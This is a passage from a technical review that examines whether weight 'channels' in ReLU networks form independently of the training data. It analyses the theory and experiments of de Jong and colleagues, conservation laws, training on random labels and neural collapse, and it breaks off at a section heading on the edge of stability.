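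The weakest of these steps is the assumption that all paths contribute equally. An inactive neuron shuts off every path through it, which in a layer of ten is a tenth of all paths, so paths are far from independent. Choromanska and colleagues made a similar assumption for their spin-glass comparison and described their assumptions as "possibly unrealistic". Setting the two shares equal has better support, because the rule proved by Du and colleagues also pushes them towards equality. But that rule concerns the squares of the weights, not their absolute values. A single weight of 1 has the same sum of squares as four weights of 0.5, but the absolute values add up to 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

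### Which neurons become strong

The equation becomes simpler if we write x_j for √r_j, which is approximately the neuron's share of the weight on either side:

dx_j/dt = ½ x_j (c_j − c̄)

Here c̄ is the layer's average growth rate, weighted by each neuron's share. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, where x_j is type j's share of the population and c_j is its fitness. Types with above-average fitness spread and those below average decline, while the shares still add up to one.

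If three neurons start with equal shares and have constant growth rates of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, each share is then proportional to e^(c_j t/2).

| Time | Share at c = 1.2 | Share at c = 1.0 | Share at c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

A neuron that grows modestly faster than the others ends up with almost all the weight if the difference in growth rates lasts. If the first and third neurons swapped growth rates at time 5, each of the three would again have one third of the weight by time 10.

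Now suppose that the growth rates are all 1 and the neurons start with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is also 1, so every bracket is zero and the shares stay the same. This is true for any starting shares. A strong neuron takes larger steps, but only in proportion to its strength, much as two bank accounts with the same interest rate keep the same ratio.

This differs from the cold magnet, where a small majority of up spins enlarges itself. De Jong and colleagues obtain a similar result when they consider small departures from the homogeneous state. If δr_j is the departure of a neuron's connectivity from 1/N², and δc_j is the departure of its growth rate from the common value, then

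dδr_j/dt ≈ (δc_j − average δc)/N²

They also include a term for the average of δr over the layer, which they take to be close to zero. The neuron's own departure δr_j does not appear on the right-hand side, so at this order the departures do not reinforce themselves. They call the homogeneous state unstable, but the departures grow because the growth rates differ. The pattern must therefore come from whatever makes the growth rates unequal and keeps them unequal.

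Strong neurons in successive layers form a channel because the weights between them are strong too. Suppose one neuron has 60% of its layer's outgoing weight and another has 60% of the next layer's incoming weight. If each connection's weight is proportional to the product of these shares for the two neurons it joins, the connection between these two has 36% of all the weight between the layers. In a homogeneous network with ten neurons per layer, it would have 1%. When this pattern repeats from layer to layer, the strong neurons form a connected set from input to output.

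### What the data still decide

The growth rate c_j combines everything the derivation does not track separately, including the inputs, the prediction errors, the activity of the paths and the signs of the neuron's weights. Some of these factors are common to the whole layer and affect only the speed of the process. For instance, if all three growth rates in the table doubled, the shares would reach their time-10 values at time 5. The prediction error is a factor in every weight's step, so the shares stop changing once the network fits its data.

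Data can also change one neuron's growth rate relative to another's. For example, a network might have two inputs, two inner ReLU neurons, A and B, and one output. In the first training example, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 2. In the second, the inputs are 0 and 1 and the right answer is 1. Neuron A starts with incoming weights of 0.01 and −0.01, neuron B with −0.01 and 0.01, and both have an outgoing weight of 0.01. A is therefore active only for the first example and B only for the second. The table shows the result of gradient descent with very small steps, using half the sum of the squared errors as the loss.

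| Time | A's outgoing weight | B's outgoing weight | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 73% |
| 2.5 | 1.02 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.83 | 63% |
| End | 1.41 | 1.00 | 59% |

A grows faster because its example has the larger right answer. Swapping the answers makes B the stronger neuron, and if both answers are 2, the neurons grow equally and there is no concentration. The early concentration is much stronger than the final one because B narrows the gap once A has fitted its example. This is a special case because the neurons start with matching weights. With random starting weights, the neurons would usually grow at different rates even if the data favoured neither.

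Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, describe rigorous results for much the same situation, with squared error, very small starting weights and infinitesimally small steps. They use a quantity called the neural correlation function:

sum over training examples of (right answer × network output)

Among weight settings of the same overall length, some maximise this function or at least meet the usual conditions for a maximum. Early in training, the weights stay tiny, and either their proportions approach those of one of these settings or the weights shrink almost to zero. The starting weights determine which of these happens, while the inputs and correct answers determine which settings are available. In the two-neuron example, training from the given start approaches the setting with all the weight on A.

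The data also affect how long this stage lasts. The weights stay near zero for a time inversely proportional to the value that the correlation function reaches. This time depends even more strongly on the size of the starting weights. By Kumar and Haupt's formula, halving the starting weights of a ReLU network with 11 layers of weights multiplies the time by about 2⁹ = 512.

In their experiments, the weights usually settle towards settings where only a few neurons have nonzero incoming and outgoing weights. This agrees with the idea of channels, but it has been observed, not proved, and it depends on the activation function. When they raised ReLU to the second power or higher, typically one neuron per layer kept nonzero weights. With ordinary ReLU, several did, and each weight was close to the product of one number for the sending neuron and one for the receiving neuron. This is the same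 proportional division of weight as in the 60% example.

The replicator equation helps explain the difference, at least for a network with one inner layer. With ordinary ReLU, doubling all of a neuron's weights doubles the speed at which they grow, so larger weights alone don't make a neuron grow faster in proportion to its size. With squared ReLU, doubling the weights quadruples that speed, so larger weights do make a neuron grow proportionally faster. Real self-amplification like the magnet's is therefore possible in a network, but ordinary ReLU doesn't produce it at this order.

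An earlier paper by Kumar and Haupt, *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025), shows that under certain conditions the sparse pattern survives after the weights leave the neighbourhood of zero, at least until training nears a saddle point, where the loss is level but not at a minimum. As they later restate it, the theorem covers linear networks and higher powers of ReLU, but not ordinary ReLU. In their experiments, training then moves from one saddle point to the next and brings more neurons into use each time. Near each saddle point, the remaining errors help determine how the unused neurons' weights develop. Constant growth rates can't describe this, because under them a neuron that had lost nearly all its share would never recover.

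De Jong and colleagues assume that the growth rates are all positive and almost equal at first, which is hard to reconcile with the random starting weights. One factor in c_j is the sum of the neuron's incoming weights divided by the sum of their absolute values. For ten random weights between −0.05 and 0.05, the first sum is typically about 0.09 in size and the second about 0.25, so the ratio is typically about 0.37 in size. It is negative for about half the neurons. In a wider layer the ratios are smaller, but about half are still negative.

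They argue that the weights should become more positive on average, because the output has to grow and large negative weights tend to make neurons inactive. They stress that this depends on how small the initial weights are. It also depends on the data, because the output only has to grow if the right answers are well away from zero. In their artificial data set, the right answers are the numbers from 1 to 11. If the answers were all zero, the network would be almost perfect before training, so its weights would hardly need to change. If the answers averaged zero, some examples would push the output up and others down, and the net effect would depend on how the answers vary with the inputs.

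The equations therefore support the claim that weight concentrates on some neurons if the weights start small, fitting the data requires them to grow, and those neurons keep a higher growth rate than others for long enough. The content of the data affects whether this happens only through these conditions, which very different data sets could satisfy. The data can also influence which neurons become strong and how quickly, and in special cases such as the two-neuron network they can prevent the concentration altogether.

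### Why the channel varies in width

De Jong and colleagues expect a channel's width to vary from layer to layer once the channel has formed. They measure the width with the amplitude a, which is N times the sum of the connectivities in a layer. The amplitude is 1 if all neurons are equally strong and N if a single neuron has all the weight, so a larger amplitude means a narrower channel. The three neurons with shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an amplitude of about 1.5.

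To derive an equation for a, they no longer treat the growth rates as independent of the neighbouring layers. A neuron connected to strong neurons should grow faster. Close to the homogeneous state this has no effect on the shares, because every neuron is connected about equally to the strong ones and they all speed up together. The effect appears only when they keep smaller terms, which is why they expect channels to form first and vary in width later. The leading term for layer l is

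da_l/dt ≈ (a_l/N²)(1 − √a_l)(c_R √a_{l+1} + c_L √a_{l−1})

where c_R and c_L are the strengths of the coupling to the next layer and to the previous one. The amplitude is never below 1, so the middle bracket is never positive, and this term can only widen the channel. It does so faster when the channel is narrow in the neighbouring layers. With ten neurons per layer, both couplings equal to 1 and a_l = 4, the rate is −0.08 if both neighbours have an amplitude of 1, and −0.24 if both have an amplitude of 9. A narrow stretch therefore tends to have wider stretches on either side.

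By itself, this inhibition term would return every layer to an amplitude of 1 and erase the channel. The full equation has further terms, which depend on the differences between neurons and can be positive. To isolate the inhibition's effect, suppose that these further terms give every layer the same constant push towards narrowing, and that this push balances the inhibition at a = 4. A small alternation between narrower and wider layers then dies out at the rate 6/N², while a small change of the same sign in all layers dies out at 10/N². Because the alternation lasts longer, a network subject to random disturbances would show more of it, so neighbouring layers would tend to differ, as de Jong and colleagues predict. But the alternation still dies out, so it would not grow into a regular wave by itself unless the further terms did more than provide a constant push.

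### Which networks does the theory cover?

De Jong and colleagues derive their equations for fully connected ReLU networks trained by gradient descent with squared error. They say the results extend to every feedforward network (one without loops) whose output is a sum over paths. They include convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small set of weights at every position, because these are equivalent to larger networks with many connections missing. They also point to a similar path-based description of transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

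A sum over paths is only the first step of the derivation, and some of the later steps don't carry over to convolutional networks or transformers. In a convolutional network, many connections share one weight, so they have to change together. For such networks, Du and colleagues prove that training preserves the balance between whole layers, but not between the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron. In a transformer, the strength of the connection between two words depends on the text being processed, so part of what acts as a weight changes with each input. Transformers also have connections that skip layers, which create short paths from input to output. The estimate of an output near 10⁻¹⁰ requires every path to be long, so it does not apply to them.

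De Jong and colleagues also say that their results apply to S-shaped activation functions in general, as long as straight pieces can approximate the curve. In their supplement, where they set out this approximation, they write only that they believe the extension should be possible. Tanh, for instance, can be approximated by −1 for inputs below −1, the input itself between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Pieces that don't pass through zero add a constant to the neuron's output, much like a bias. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020) gives an expansion that also includes paths starting in later layers, where such constants enter. This extends the output formula, but not the equation for connectivity.

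The choice of loss is probably a smaller restriction. In a network with one output, squared error affects each weight's step only through the factor Y − Ŷ, and another differentiable loss would replace that factor with a different one.

The size of the starting weights is a more serious limit. ReLU networks are commonly started with random weights of typical size √(2/n) for a neuron with n inputs, which keeps signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. For ten inputs this is about 0.45, compared with about 0.03 in the standard runs of de Jong and colleagues. The output of a network started this way is not vanishingly small, so its weights don't have to grow by a large factor. Kumar and Haupt note that when the starting weights are large enough, they stay close to their initial values throughout training, and the theory gives no reason to expect channels in that case.

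## Do experiments show that this structure is independent of the data?

De Jong and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of four data sets and looked for the channels and varying widths that their theory predicts. Their best-supported finding, that a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grow in step, follows from a theorem that holds for any data. The evidence for channels is weaker. It comes mostly from networks that had learned their task, and the experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation.

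### The networks and the data

| Data set | Task | Training and test examples | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters | Give the number, from 1 to 11, of a point's cluster | 8,192 and 2,048 | 10 |
| MNIST | Name the handwritten digit in an image | 60,000 and 10,000 | 10 |
| White wine | Predict a quality score from 11 measurements | 3,918 and 980 | 11 |
| California housing | Predict a price from 8 features | 16,512 and 4,128 | 8 |

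Each network has ten inner layers of equal width and one output neuron, so even a network that processes images of digits outputs a single number. For three of the data sets, the width equals the number of inputs. MNIST images have far too many pixels for that, so the MNIST networks start with two extra layers of 128 and 32 neurons. De Jong and colleagues studied the structure only in the ten narrow layers that follow.

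The weights and biases start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. Training uses squared error, batches of 256 examples and 250 passes through the data (150 for MNIST), which comes to 8,000 steps for the clusters. The learning algorithm is Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Unless they state otherwise, de Jong and colleagues kept only the networks whose test accuracy was above the median for their data set, to remove those that had failed to learn.

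Two of these choices differ from the derivation, which sets all biases to zero and uses plain gradient descent. Both differences affect what the results can show.

### Why incoming and outgoing weights match

De Jong and colleagues first compare each neuron's share of its layer's incoming weight with its share of the outgoing weight. Across 50 networks and three data sets, the two shares fall close to a straight line when plotted against each other. They take this as confirmation that channels form.

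However, the balance rule of Du and colleagues already predicts a close match, because under this rule, the difference between the sums of squares of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights stays constant. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a short proof of the rule for whole layers, and the same argument works for one neuron.

Multiply all the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron, and its bias, by a positive number α, and divide its outgoing weights by α. The neuron's own output becomes α times as large, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), and the smaller outgoing weights cancel this exactly. The network still computes the same function, so its loss is the same on any data set. The derivative of the loss with respect to α is therefore zero. At α = 1, this means

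Σ w ∂L/∂w over incoming weights = Σ w ∂L/∂w over outgoing weights

where the bias counts as an incoming weight. With infinitesimal steps, each weight changes at the rate −∂L/∂w, so its square changes at the rate −2w ∂L/∂w. The two sums of squares therefore change at the same rate, and their difference stays constant. The data enter only through L, and the proof works for every L that depends on the network's output.

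Suppose that the squares of a neuron's incoming weights initially sum to 0.01, and those of its outgoing weights sum to 0.02, twice as much. The rule preserves only the difference between the two sums, so if the first grows to 4.00, the second must grow to 4.01, which is almost equal. The weights therefore become balanced when they grow far beyond their starting values.

With ten weights between −0.05 and 0.05, each sum starts at about 0.008 and the two typically differ by about 0.003, which soon becomes negligible as the sums grow. With ten weights between −1 and 1, each sum starts at about 3.3 and the two typically differ by about 1.3. If a neuron's sums start at 4.0 and 2.7 and each grows by 4, they end at 8.0 and 6.7 and still differ by 1.3. The rule therefore predicts that the two sides will match closely when the starting weights are small and much more loosely when they are large,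 whatever the data.

Du and colleagues checked the rule for whole layers in a network with three layers of weights and 1,000 training examples. In one run, the sum of squared weights in each layer started at about 0.1, and the three sums ended at 42.9, 43.8 and 43.7. In a second run, the sums started at about 10, 1 and 0.1 and ended at 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. The first layer's sum went from about ten times the second's to 1.2 times.

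A close match doesn't by itself show that a channel has formed. If one neuron had 9% of the weight on both sides and another had 11%, both would lie on the straight line without forming a channel. The match also isn't an independent test of the theory, because de Jong and colleagues use it in their derivation.

Real training takes steps of finite size, which breaks the rule slightly. For a single path with weights u and v, input x and error e, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies u² − v² by 1 − (ηex)². If η = 0.01 and ex = 1, the difference shrinks by 0.01% per step. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove more generally in *Transformative or Conservative?* that, under suitable assumptions, the departure from the rule scales with the square of the learning rate. Their results also imply that weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight a little at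 each step, makes the difference shrink exponentially and so improves the balance.

Adam is a bigger departure. Marcotte and colleagues analyse a simplified version, in which every weight moves by the same amount at each step and only the direction depends on the slope. They searched computationally for quantities that this algorithm conserves in linear networks with two layers of weights, and found none except when each layer has just one weight.

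For example, suppose a neuron has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and simplified Adam moves all of them from near 0 to 1. The sums of squares are then 10 and 1, whereas gradient descent would have kept them nearly equal. In the experiments of de Jong and colleagues, most neurons have equal numbers of incoming and outgoing weights, so Adam could still produce a rough balance, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

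Marcotte and colleagues define a conservation law as a quantity that stays constant for any starting weights and any data set, and it is hard to think of a stricter form of independence from the data. They also derive such laws for attention layers, the part of a transformer that relates words to each other, and show that adding a skip connection to a block of layers leaves its laws unchanged. For ReLU networks with one inner layer, an earlier proof shows that the balance rules are the only such laws. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) describes it as an open question whether deeper networks have others, although numerical computations suggest that they do not.

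Channels are absent at the start of training and appear during it, so unlike the quantities in these laws, they are not conserved. The case for their independence from the data therefore has to rest on the theory of growth rates and on experiments.

### Do channels form?

De Jong and colleagues show snapshots of a network trained on the clusters, in which strong connections gradually gather into a channel. To measure this, they remove every weight whose absolute value is below the mean, then count the neurons in each layer that still connect to the output. The count stays about the same from layer to layer in a network with random weights, but falls significantly in the trained networks.

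In a random network with ten neurons per layer, the pruning removes about half of the 100 weights between two layers. When all ten neurons in the next layer are reachable, a neuron is cut off from them only if the pruning removes all ten of its connections to them, which happens about once in a thousand cases. If four neurons in each layer carry nearly all the weight, only the 16 connections between them survive, and the count of reachable neurons per layer is four.

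One caption gives the cut-off as the median instead of the mean. This matters because a median cut-off always leaves 50 of the 100 connections, so many of the weaker neurons would remain reachable even if there were a clear channel.

A comparison with random weights also can't distinguish strong neurons from strong individual weights. If training made one weight in ten large and scattered these weights at random, each neuron would have an average of one surviving connection to the previous layer. Some would have none and others would lead to the same neuron, so the count would fall from layer to layer without any channel. A better comparison would shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys any concentration on particular neurons. A larger fall in the count in the trained network than in the shuffled one would be good evidence for channels.

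De Jong and colleagues also solved their equation for connectivity numerically, with 20 neurons and random growth rates. The neurons split into a strong group and a weak group. This confirms that the equation behaves as they say, but the calculation assumes lasting differences between growth rates, and the experiments still have to show where these come from.

The biases are one possible source. With inputs of about 1, the weighted inputs of a neuron in the third inner layer typically add up to about 0.002 at the start, while its bias is typically about 0.03. The same is true in later layers. About half of the neurons in these layers have a negative bias and are therefore inactive for practically every training example.

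De Jong and colleagues mention in their supplement that the weights of a neuron that is inactive for every example don't change. Suppose that five neurons in each layer are inactive and the weights between the active ones grow tenfold. Each active neuron then has about 17% of the weight in its layer, and each inactive one has about 3%. Weights between active and inactive neurons stay small, so the active neurons form a connected set from input to output, which meets de Jong and colleagues' definition of a channel.

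This explanation would account for the lasting differences in growth rate that the theory needs, because an inactive neuron has a growth rate of zero. It can't be the full explanation, because some inactive neurons will receive enough input to overcome their biases once the previous layer's outputs have grown. But if it explains most of the effect, the channel is largely independent of the data for a less interesting reason than the one de Jong and colleagues give. The starting biases would already have divided the neurons into two groups, and training would have made the division visible in the weights. Training the same networks with all biases fixed at zero would test this.

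Adam also weakens the mechanism in the derivation, in which a large weight makes the weights connected to it change in larger steps. A simplified version of Adam removes this effect because all its steps have the same size. Suppose two weights start at 0.01 and 0.04, so the smaller is 20% of their total. If both rise by 0.01 in each of ten steps, they reach 0.11 and 0.14, and the smaller is now 44% of the total. If both had grown in proportion to their size, the smaller would still be 20%. The full version of Adam averages slopes over recent steps, so its steps are less uniform, but it also tends to even out growth among active neurons. Repeating the experiments with plain gradient descent would test the theory more directly.

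### Larger starting weights

The theory requires the weights to grow a lot during training, so de Jong and colleagues predict that the pattern won't form when the starting weights are large. They trained 50 networks on the clusters with starting weights between −1 and 1, a standard deviation 20 times the usual one. Of these, 48 reached a test accuracy above 90%, and none showed the pattern. Of 100 networks with the usual small starting weights, 32 reached that accuracy, and all 32 showed the pattern.

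De Jong and colleagues give a p-value of 4.6 × 10⁻²³ for the difference between 32 out of 32 and 0 out of 48. This is the probability of such a complete separation if the starting weights made no difference, so the result is strong evidence that small starting weights are important for the pattern.

It is less clear that the predicted instability is why the pattern fades, because two other explanations also predict fading when the starting weights are large. The balance rule predicts a looser match between incoming and outgoing weights. In the explanation based on inactive neurons, an inactive neuron that starts with large weights keeps them, so it doesn't stand out as weak.

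De Jong and colleagues also varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from 0.03 to 0.6, with 30 networks at each value. This range runs from near their usual setting to near the setting used in the runs without a pattern. The common choice for ReLU neurons with ten inputs, about 0.45, is much nearer the upper end. The clearest evidence for channels therefore comes from networks with unusually small starting weights.

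### Does the width alternate between layers?

The theory also predicts that a channel will be alternately narrower and wider from one layer to the next. To measure the width, de Jong and colleagues use the Shannon entropy of the connectivities in a layer. They first divide the connectivities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and then compute

H = −Σ p_j ln p_j

where p_j is the result for neuron j. The entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if all ten neurons are equally strong, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if four neurons are equally strong and the others have no weight. A wide channel has a high entropy.

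De Jong and colleagues then take the change in entropy from each layer to the next and correlate these changes across layers. After training, neighbouring changes are negatively correlated, so a decrease tends to follow an increase. They say this reflects a period of two layers.

Neighbouring changes would be negatively correlated even if the widths were independent of each other. Suppose the entropies of three successive layers, H₁, H₂ and H₃, are independent and each has variance σ². The changes are H₂ − H₁ and H₃ − H₂, so a high H₂ raises the first and lowers the second. Their covariance is −σ² and each has variance 2σ², which gives a correlation of −1/2. For the same reason, an unusually hot day tends to follow a rise in temperature and precede a fall, even if the weather has no two-day cycle.

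The correlation between changes two layers apart is more informative. It is zero if the widths are independent, because the two changes have no layer in common, and positive if the widths alternate regularly. The table shows the expected correlations when the width alternates between A above and A below its average, with added independent random variation of standard deviation σ.

| Alternation | One layer apart | Two layers apart | Three layers apart |
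|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| A = σ/2 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| A = σ | −0.83 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| No random variation | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The correlation between changes in width would show that the widths alternate only if it were clearly below −0.5 one layer apart, not just negative, or clearly above zero two layers apart. De Jong and colleagues say they used changes because they expect these, rather than particular widths, to be correlated. A simpler test would be to subtract each layer's average width over many networks and correlate what remains. That correlation would be zero if the layers were independent, and negative if neighbouring layers inhibited each other as the theory describes.

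### Does the pattern affect performance?

De Jong and colleagues say the emergence they found "impacts the achievable performance of deep neural networks". Their main evidence comes from the 100 networks with small starting weights. All 32 with accuracy above 90% had the pattern, compared with 3 of the 19 with accuracy below 50%. They give a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and suggest the pattern might contribute to the network's function.

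Learning could just as well cause the pattern. A network can fail on the cluster task by answering 6 for every point, because 6 is the average of the numbers from 1 to 11 and so has the lowest squared error of any constant answer. If the clusters are equally large, this answer is right about 9% of the time. The network can produce it with its output bias alone, so its other weights need not grow. A network that learns to tell the clusters apart has to strengthen some of its connections, which can produce any pattern that depends on such growth.

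The networks with large starting weights show that the pattern isn't necessary for good performance, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge. Of those networks, 96% exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 32% of those with small starting weights. The gap doesn't prove that the pattern is harmful, because very small starting weights make deep networks hard to train regardless of the pattern. To find out whether the pattern helps, an experimenter would have to suppress it without changing the starting weights or the data, and see whether accuracy fell.

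De Jong and colleagues also relate the pattern to how a network represents its data. They define a layer's embedding dimension as the largest number of its neurons that any single example activates. If one example activates neurons A and B and another activates only C, the dimension is two. They find that changes in this number from layer to layer correlate strongly with changes in the entropy of the connectivities.

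They regard this as a non-trivial result because the entropy depends only on the weights, whereas the dimension depends on which neurons are active. But a layer with more neurons that are inactive for every example would score lower on both measures. Such neurons don't count towards the dimension, and their weights stay small while others grow, which lowers the entropy. The correlation could therefore arise even if the pattern of weights did nothing to help the network interpret its data.

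A layer that represents data in more dimensions can make categories easier to separate, and a layer that uses fewer can compress the data and help a network generalise. De Jong and colleagues suggest that a channel of varying width might do both in turn. They don't claim to have shown a benefit, and they say any benefit depends on the particular weights and data.

Finally, De Jong and colleagues suggest a possible link to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. According to this hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller one that could perform about as well if trained alone. Researchers usually look for these subnetworks, or "winning tickets", by training the large network, removing its smallest weights, resetting the remaining weights to their starting values and training again. De Jong and colleagues ask whether their channels might be winning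 tickets, and whether their theory could improve the search.

An overlap between the two would not be surprising, because the usual method keeps the strongest weights and a channel consists of strongly weighted neurons. A better test would be to keep only the neurons of a channel, reset their weights, retrain them and compare the result with that of an equally large set of randomly chosen neurons treated the same way. If the channel learned better, that would support the connection, but it would also raise the question of how a structure that forms regardless of the task comes to contain the weights best suited to that task.

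### What the four data sets can show

In all four data sets, the inputs help to predict the answers, and the answers (cluster numbers, digits, quality scores and prices) are never negative. Because they are never negative, all four meet the theory's condition that the output has to rise from near zero. Subtracting the average from the answers before training would break this condition without making the task harder.

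The claim is also narrower because the main measurements include only the more accurate half of the networks. The pattern is rare among the networks that did worst on the clusters. The results therefore concern networks that have learned something from their data, and don't show that training produces the pattern when there is nothing to learn.

Tests with random labels or noise as input could separate these possibilities, but De Jong and colleagues report none. An experimenter could first renumber the clusters at random, so that cluster 3 becomes cluster 8, for example. The task would still be learnable, but the numbers would relate differently to the positions of the points. The experimenter could then shuffle the answers among individual points. This would leave nothing to learn, since a network with about a thousand weights could not realistically memorise 8,192 random answers. If the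 pattern still appeared after the first change but not the second, it would depend on having something to learn but not on what that was. If it appeared after both, the claim of independence would be much stronger.

Another useful experiment would be to train networks with identical starting weights and biases on different data sets. The networks for the clusters and MNIST both have ten layers of ten neurons, so those layers could start with the same values. If the channel ran through the same neurons each time, the starting values would determine its position. If it moved, that would show that the data affect its position, even though a channel formed in both cases. Many of the channel's neurons should be the same in both networks if the explanation based on inactive neurons is right.

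All of these networks are also small, with layers of 8 to 11 neurons, so the experiments can't show whether the pattern becomes sharper as a network grows. Wider layers would make it easier to distinguish a channel from chance, since a few strong neurons among ten are less remarkable than a few among a thousand. As of October 2026, the paper appears to have no journal version, independent replication or published reply, so the evidence for the channels comes from a single group.

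## What else does training produce whatever the data?

De Jong and colleagues didn't test their channels on shuffled answers or noise, but other researchers have run such tests on larger networks. Those researchers have also measured other regularities of training on many more data sets. These regularities include a symmetrical arrangement of classes in the last layer, a limit on how sharply the loss curves, a preference for simple functions, and directions shared by the weights of separately trained models. In each case the data still determine much, including which tasks the network can do.

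### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to all the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then trained several networks with the same settings they had used with the correct labels. The table compares runs without weight decay or other aids to generalisation.

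| Network | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three inner layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Only the labels changed, so they caused the first network's loss of 76 percentage points in test accuracy. The network could still fit its training set, but it classified new photographs no better than guessing, which gives 10%. It could also fit the training set when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

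This kind of memorisation needs a large network. The small Inception has about 1.6 million weights for 50,000 images, or 33 per image. The networks of de Jong and colleagues are far too small for it, so testing whether channels form when a network memorises random labels would require wider layers or fewer examples.

The result also created a puzzle, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still discusses. According to classical learning theory, a learner generalises well if it can only represent a limited range of patterns. These networks can represent almost any labelling, yet they generalise well when the labels are real.

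Randomizing the labels does not change the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) looked for traces of the images in the weights of networks trained this way. They used principal components. The first principal component of a set of points is the direction in which the points vary most, and each later one is the direction of most variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a pair of them varies mostly by both getting brighter or darker together, and only slightly by one getting brighter than the other.

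Maennel and colleagues prove that the first layer's weights acquire the same principal components as the inputs, on average over many runs. The proof assumes that the inputs come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero and that the starting weights have no preferred direction. It holds for any learning rate and any number of random labels, because it relies only on symmetry. Suppose each input has two pixels that vary equally. Swapping them doesn't change the distribution of inputs, labels or starting weights, so it can't change the distribution of trained weights. The trained weights must therefore have the same two principal components as the inputs, one in which both pixels rise together and one in which one rises as the other falls.

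These axes come from the data. If the pixels were independent noise of equal strength, all directions would be equivalent and the weights would have no preferred axes. Even with random labels, training here still follows a rule that copies structure from the inputs into the weights.

The copied structure can speed up later learning. Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. It learned the second set faster than a new network did, even after they scaled its weights back to their original overall size. With a different starting scale and a different number of random classes, the earlier training slowed learning instead. They attribute the slowdown to specialisation in the later layers, which left more ReLU neurons inactive. In both cases, final test accuracy on real labels was lower than for a network trained from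 scratch.

### Neural collapse

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn each image into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer has one neuron per class. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the features, called a score, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network classifies practically every training image correctly.

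Neural collapse is a set of four changes observed as networks train. The features of all training images in a class converge on the class average. The class averages become equally far from the overall average, and the lines from the overall average to each of them form equal angles with each other. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average. Finally, the network comes to assign each image to the class whose average is nearest to the image's features.

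With three classes, we can work out the angle. Let a, b and c be the class averages, each of length 1. If the classes are equally large, measuring from the overall average makes a + b + c = 0. The squared length of this sum is also zero, and multiplying it out gives

0 = 3 + 6 cos θ

where θ is the angle between any two averages. So cos θ = −1/2 and θ = 120°, and the averages form an equilateral triangle. We can place them at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If an image has the features (0.2, 0.5), its scores for the three classes are 0.20, 0.33 and −0.53, so the network picks the second class. The distances to the averages are 0.94, 0.79 and 1.53, so the nearest average gives the same answer. For C classes, cos θ = −1/(C − 1), which is the widest equal separation possible. With ten classes the angle is about 96°.

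Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, using seven image collections and three architectures. For each of the 21 combinations they chose the learning rate with the best final test result, and all 21 of the chosen networks moved towards this geometry. The images ranged from handwritten digits to photographs in 1,000 classes, so the geometry doesn't depend on what the images show. But the task was always classification, with classes of equal size. Very unequal classes would remove the symmetry behind the equal angles.

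The same angles are already in the labels. Training represents the three classes as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting their average from each gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and so on, and the cosine of the angle between any two of the results is −1/2. Training didn't have to copy this arrangement into the features, because the last layer could have produced the right answers from class averages at unequal angles. So the symmetry comes from how people encode the labels, and training reproduces it in the features.

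In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) give an informal derivation for networks without activation functions. When the starting weights are small, the balance between layers forces both layers to use the same number of independent directions, and labels for C classes have only C such directions. The argument depends on the form of the labels, not the content of the images, so it should also apply to random labels if the network can fit them.

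Neural collapse begins before a network has fitted all its training data and then strengthens gradually, according to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024). Whether collapse improves performance on new data is uncertain. In the experiments of Papyan and colleagues, test accuracy typically rose by about 0.35 percentage points after the network had fitted its training set, but it fell in two of the three ImageNet networks. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of test images need not collapse when those of training images do, and that in several settings more collapse was associated with worse test performance. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes neural collapse as an empirical phenomenon that theorists are trying to explain. The conditions they study include network size,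 the loss and the learning algorithm.

### The edge of stability

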